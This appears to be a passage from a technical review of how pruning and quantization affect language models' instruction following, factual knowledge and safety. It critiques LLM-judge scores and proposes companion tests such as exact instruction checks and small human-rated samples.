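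Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, measured the effects of compression separately for different abilities. They pruned instruction-tuned models by half and did not tune them afterwards. They tested instruction following with IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Removing two of every four weights from Llama 3.1 8B reduced the share of individual requirements it met from 82.4% to 52.5%. The share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell further, from 74.7% to 39.4%. Pruning weights from anywhere in the network, without the two-in-four pattern, did less harm. Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement on 71.7% of prompts before pruning, 63.6% after pruning without the pattern, and 45.5% after pruning with it. A program that checks each requirement will catch a broken one that a judge comparing two long answers may overlook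 among several that the model met.

The pruned models retained broad academic knowledge better than knowledge about particular characters, so a test built from well-known facts can understate what a model has lost. Similarity to a reference answer is a poor substitute for checking the facts. Ning and colleagues also found that on TruthfulQA, the pruned models' written answers remained fairly similar to the reference answers, while their ability to choose the true option fell more.

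Safety can change separately from ability. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared pruned, quantized and distilled models with their parent models. Only the distilled ones had further training. When the same method was used to remove half the weights from two models, Llama 3.1 8B kept 40% of its reasoning score and all of its safety score, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 79% of its reasoning score and 77% of its safety score.

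Across 17 compressed models, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. The correlations with retained truthfulness, robustness and ethics were between 0.73 and 0.90. With only 17 models, a true correlation of 0.4 between performance and safety would be easy to miss. Still, the Qwen result alone is reason enough to test safety directly.

In the same study, the narrower version of NVIDIA's pruned and distilled Llama model kept 95% of the parent's knowledge score but only 45% of its instruction-following score. NVIDIA's public pruned models lack the parent's instruction tuning, so unequal tuning probably accounts for some of the gap here too.

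A broken model can also look safe. When Xu and colleagues pruned models heavily by removing the smallest weights, the measured toxicity of the output dropped close to zero because the output was no longer language. Bias in answers to multiple-choice questions stayed the same or rose with most pruning methods. Anyone reporting a safety score for a pruned model should also report how many of its answers were readable.

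### When a judge prefers the pruned model's reasoning

Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, removed 20% of Qwen3-8B's weights without further training. GPT-4o scored the reasoning that the pruned and original models wrote for the 30 mathematics problems in AIME24, and it gave the pruned model higher scores. The table shows these scores beside accuracy, averaged over three runs, at two limits on the length of the reasoning.

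| Limit in tokens | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, pruned | Judge's score, unpruned | Judge's score, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 43.3% | 57.8% | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| 8,192 | 57.8% | 56.7% | 2.23 | 2.30 |

The paper calls the differences in the judge's scores modest but consistent, and takes them as support for its finding that this kind of pruning preserves reasoning. It gives neither the scale nor error bars. Suppose GPT-4o scored one solution per problem and its scores had a standard deviation of one point. Treating the two sets of scores as independent, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of

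√(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26

which is twice the larger of the two differences. Noise could easily explain both.

GPT-4o's scores may also be a poor measure of reasoning quality. When the token limit rose from 2,048 to 8,192, the share of problems the unpruned model solved rose by over 14 percentage points, but its judge score fell from 2.50 to 2.23. GPT-4o may have given lower scores to long, meandering reasoning, or failed to assess the mathematics correctly. Comparing its scores for correct and incorrect solutions would be a simple check. If they were about the same, the scores would not be evidence of how good the reasoning was.

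The accuracy figures don't show clearly whether pruning helped. At the lower token limit, the pruned model solved about four more of the 30 problems, but at the higher limit it had no lead. With a limit of 512 tokens, the pruned model solved 62.2%, more than it did with 8,192. More room for reasoning should help, so either these figures vary by several points by chance or the limit didn't work as intended.

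On GPQA-Diamond, a larger set of science questions, the two versions both scored 49.3% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and scored 58.8% and 59.3% with a limit of 8,192. A Llama model pruned the same way did worse than its parent on AIME24 at both limits. Removing 20% of the weights probably did Qwen3-8B little harm. The evidence that pruning improved the model's reasoning is weak, and the judge's scores add almost nothing to that evidence.

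### Human ratings of compressed models

None of these studies reports having independent human raters compare a pruned model's answers with those of its parent or a rival. This is a gap in the evidence, because the general figures for agreement between LLM judges and people come from models with different faults.

Dutta and colleagues came closest by reading the MT-Bench answers of Llama-2-70B and two quantized versions themselves. GPT-4 had scored the more compressed version only 0.4 points out of ten below the original, and its MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's. But the researchers found it significantly worse. It often ignored instructions, made more mistakes and rambled. When asked to start every sentence with an A, it capitalised the second word of each sentence instead. The researchers picked ten examples from about 30 with similar problems, and call their reading subjective.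 Their examples show that a compressed model can have serious faults despite a small difference in scores, but not how common such faults are.

Von Rad and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on 200 items. GPT-4o agreed with people on 97% and a smaller classifier for harmful answers on 91%. They also report κ, which corrects agreement for chance using the same formula as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure. It was 0.957 for GPT-4o and 0.714 for the classifier. These values imply chance agreement of roughly 30% and 69%, so the classifier's 91% is only about 22 points above chance. GPT-4o's result is strong, but it comes from tests of reliability, such as whether a model gives a safe answer. Choosing the better of two flawed answers to an open-ended request is harder, so we can't assume 97% agreement for win rates.

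A small human sample can still reveal a serious bias in the judge. Suppose people label 100 random pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and disagree with the judge on 30. If the judge favoured each model in 15 of those, its errors look random. If it favoured the pruned model in 24 of the 30, it probably leans towards that model, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 such samples.

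Human raters need time and the means to look things up. Those who judge by tone, as the crowd workers in the study by Gudibande and colleagues seem to have done, will confirm the verdicts of an LLM judge that does the same.

### A minimal set of companion tests

Five tests cover most of what a win rate does not measure. Both models should be tested after the same tuning and in the form in which the judge compared them.

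1. **Closed-book facts.** The models write short answers to a few hundred factual questions, with no passage to read. Some of the questions should be about obscure facts. Scoring the same questions as multiple choice shows whether a model can still recognise answers that it fails to write.
2. **Exact instruction checks.** A program checks requirements such as length and format. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives an interval of about ±4 points for a score near 50%.
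3. **Flips.** The researcher compares the pruned model with its parent, and uses two tuned copies of the parent as the baseline.
4. **Safety.** The test should include harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them, and harmless requests that it should not refuse.
5. **A human sample.** People label about 100 random pairs from the judged comparison.

When a companion test conflicts with the win rate, the conflict usually suggests where to look.

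| Test | Wins with the judge, does badly here | Loses with the judge, does well here |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The judge may be rewarding fluent but false answers | The model may ramble, fail to stop or need more tuning |
| Instructions | The judge may be overlooking broken requirements, or the prompts contain few | The answers may obey the request but lack substance |
| Flips | The model may be good but behave differently from its parent, so products built on the parent need new tests | The model may be close to a parent that is itself weaker than the rival |
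| Safety | The judge may be rewarding help with harmful requests, or the prompts include none | The model may refuse too much or write text too broken to do harm |
| Human sample | The judge may favour the pruned model's length, layout or origin | The judge may favour the rival for the same reasons |

The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely it is that at least one will conflict with the win rate by chance. If two models are equally good and a researcher runs five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Researchers should choose the tests before seeing any results, report all of them, and repeat any test that gives a surprising result on new questions before using it to explain the win rate.
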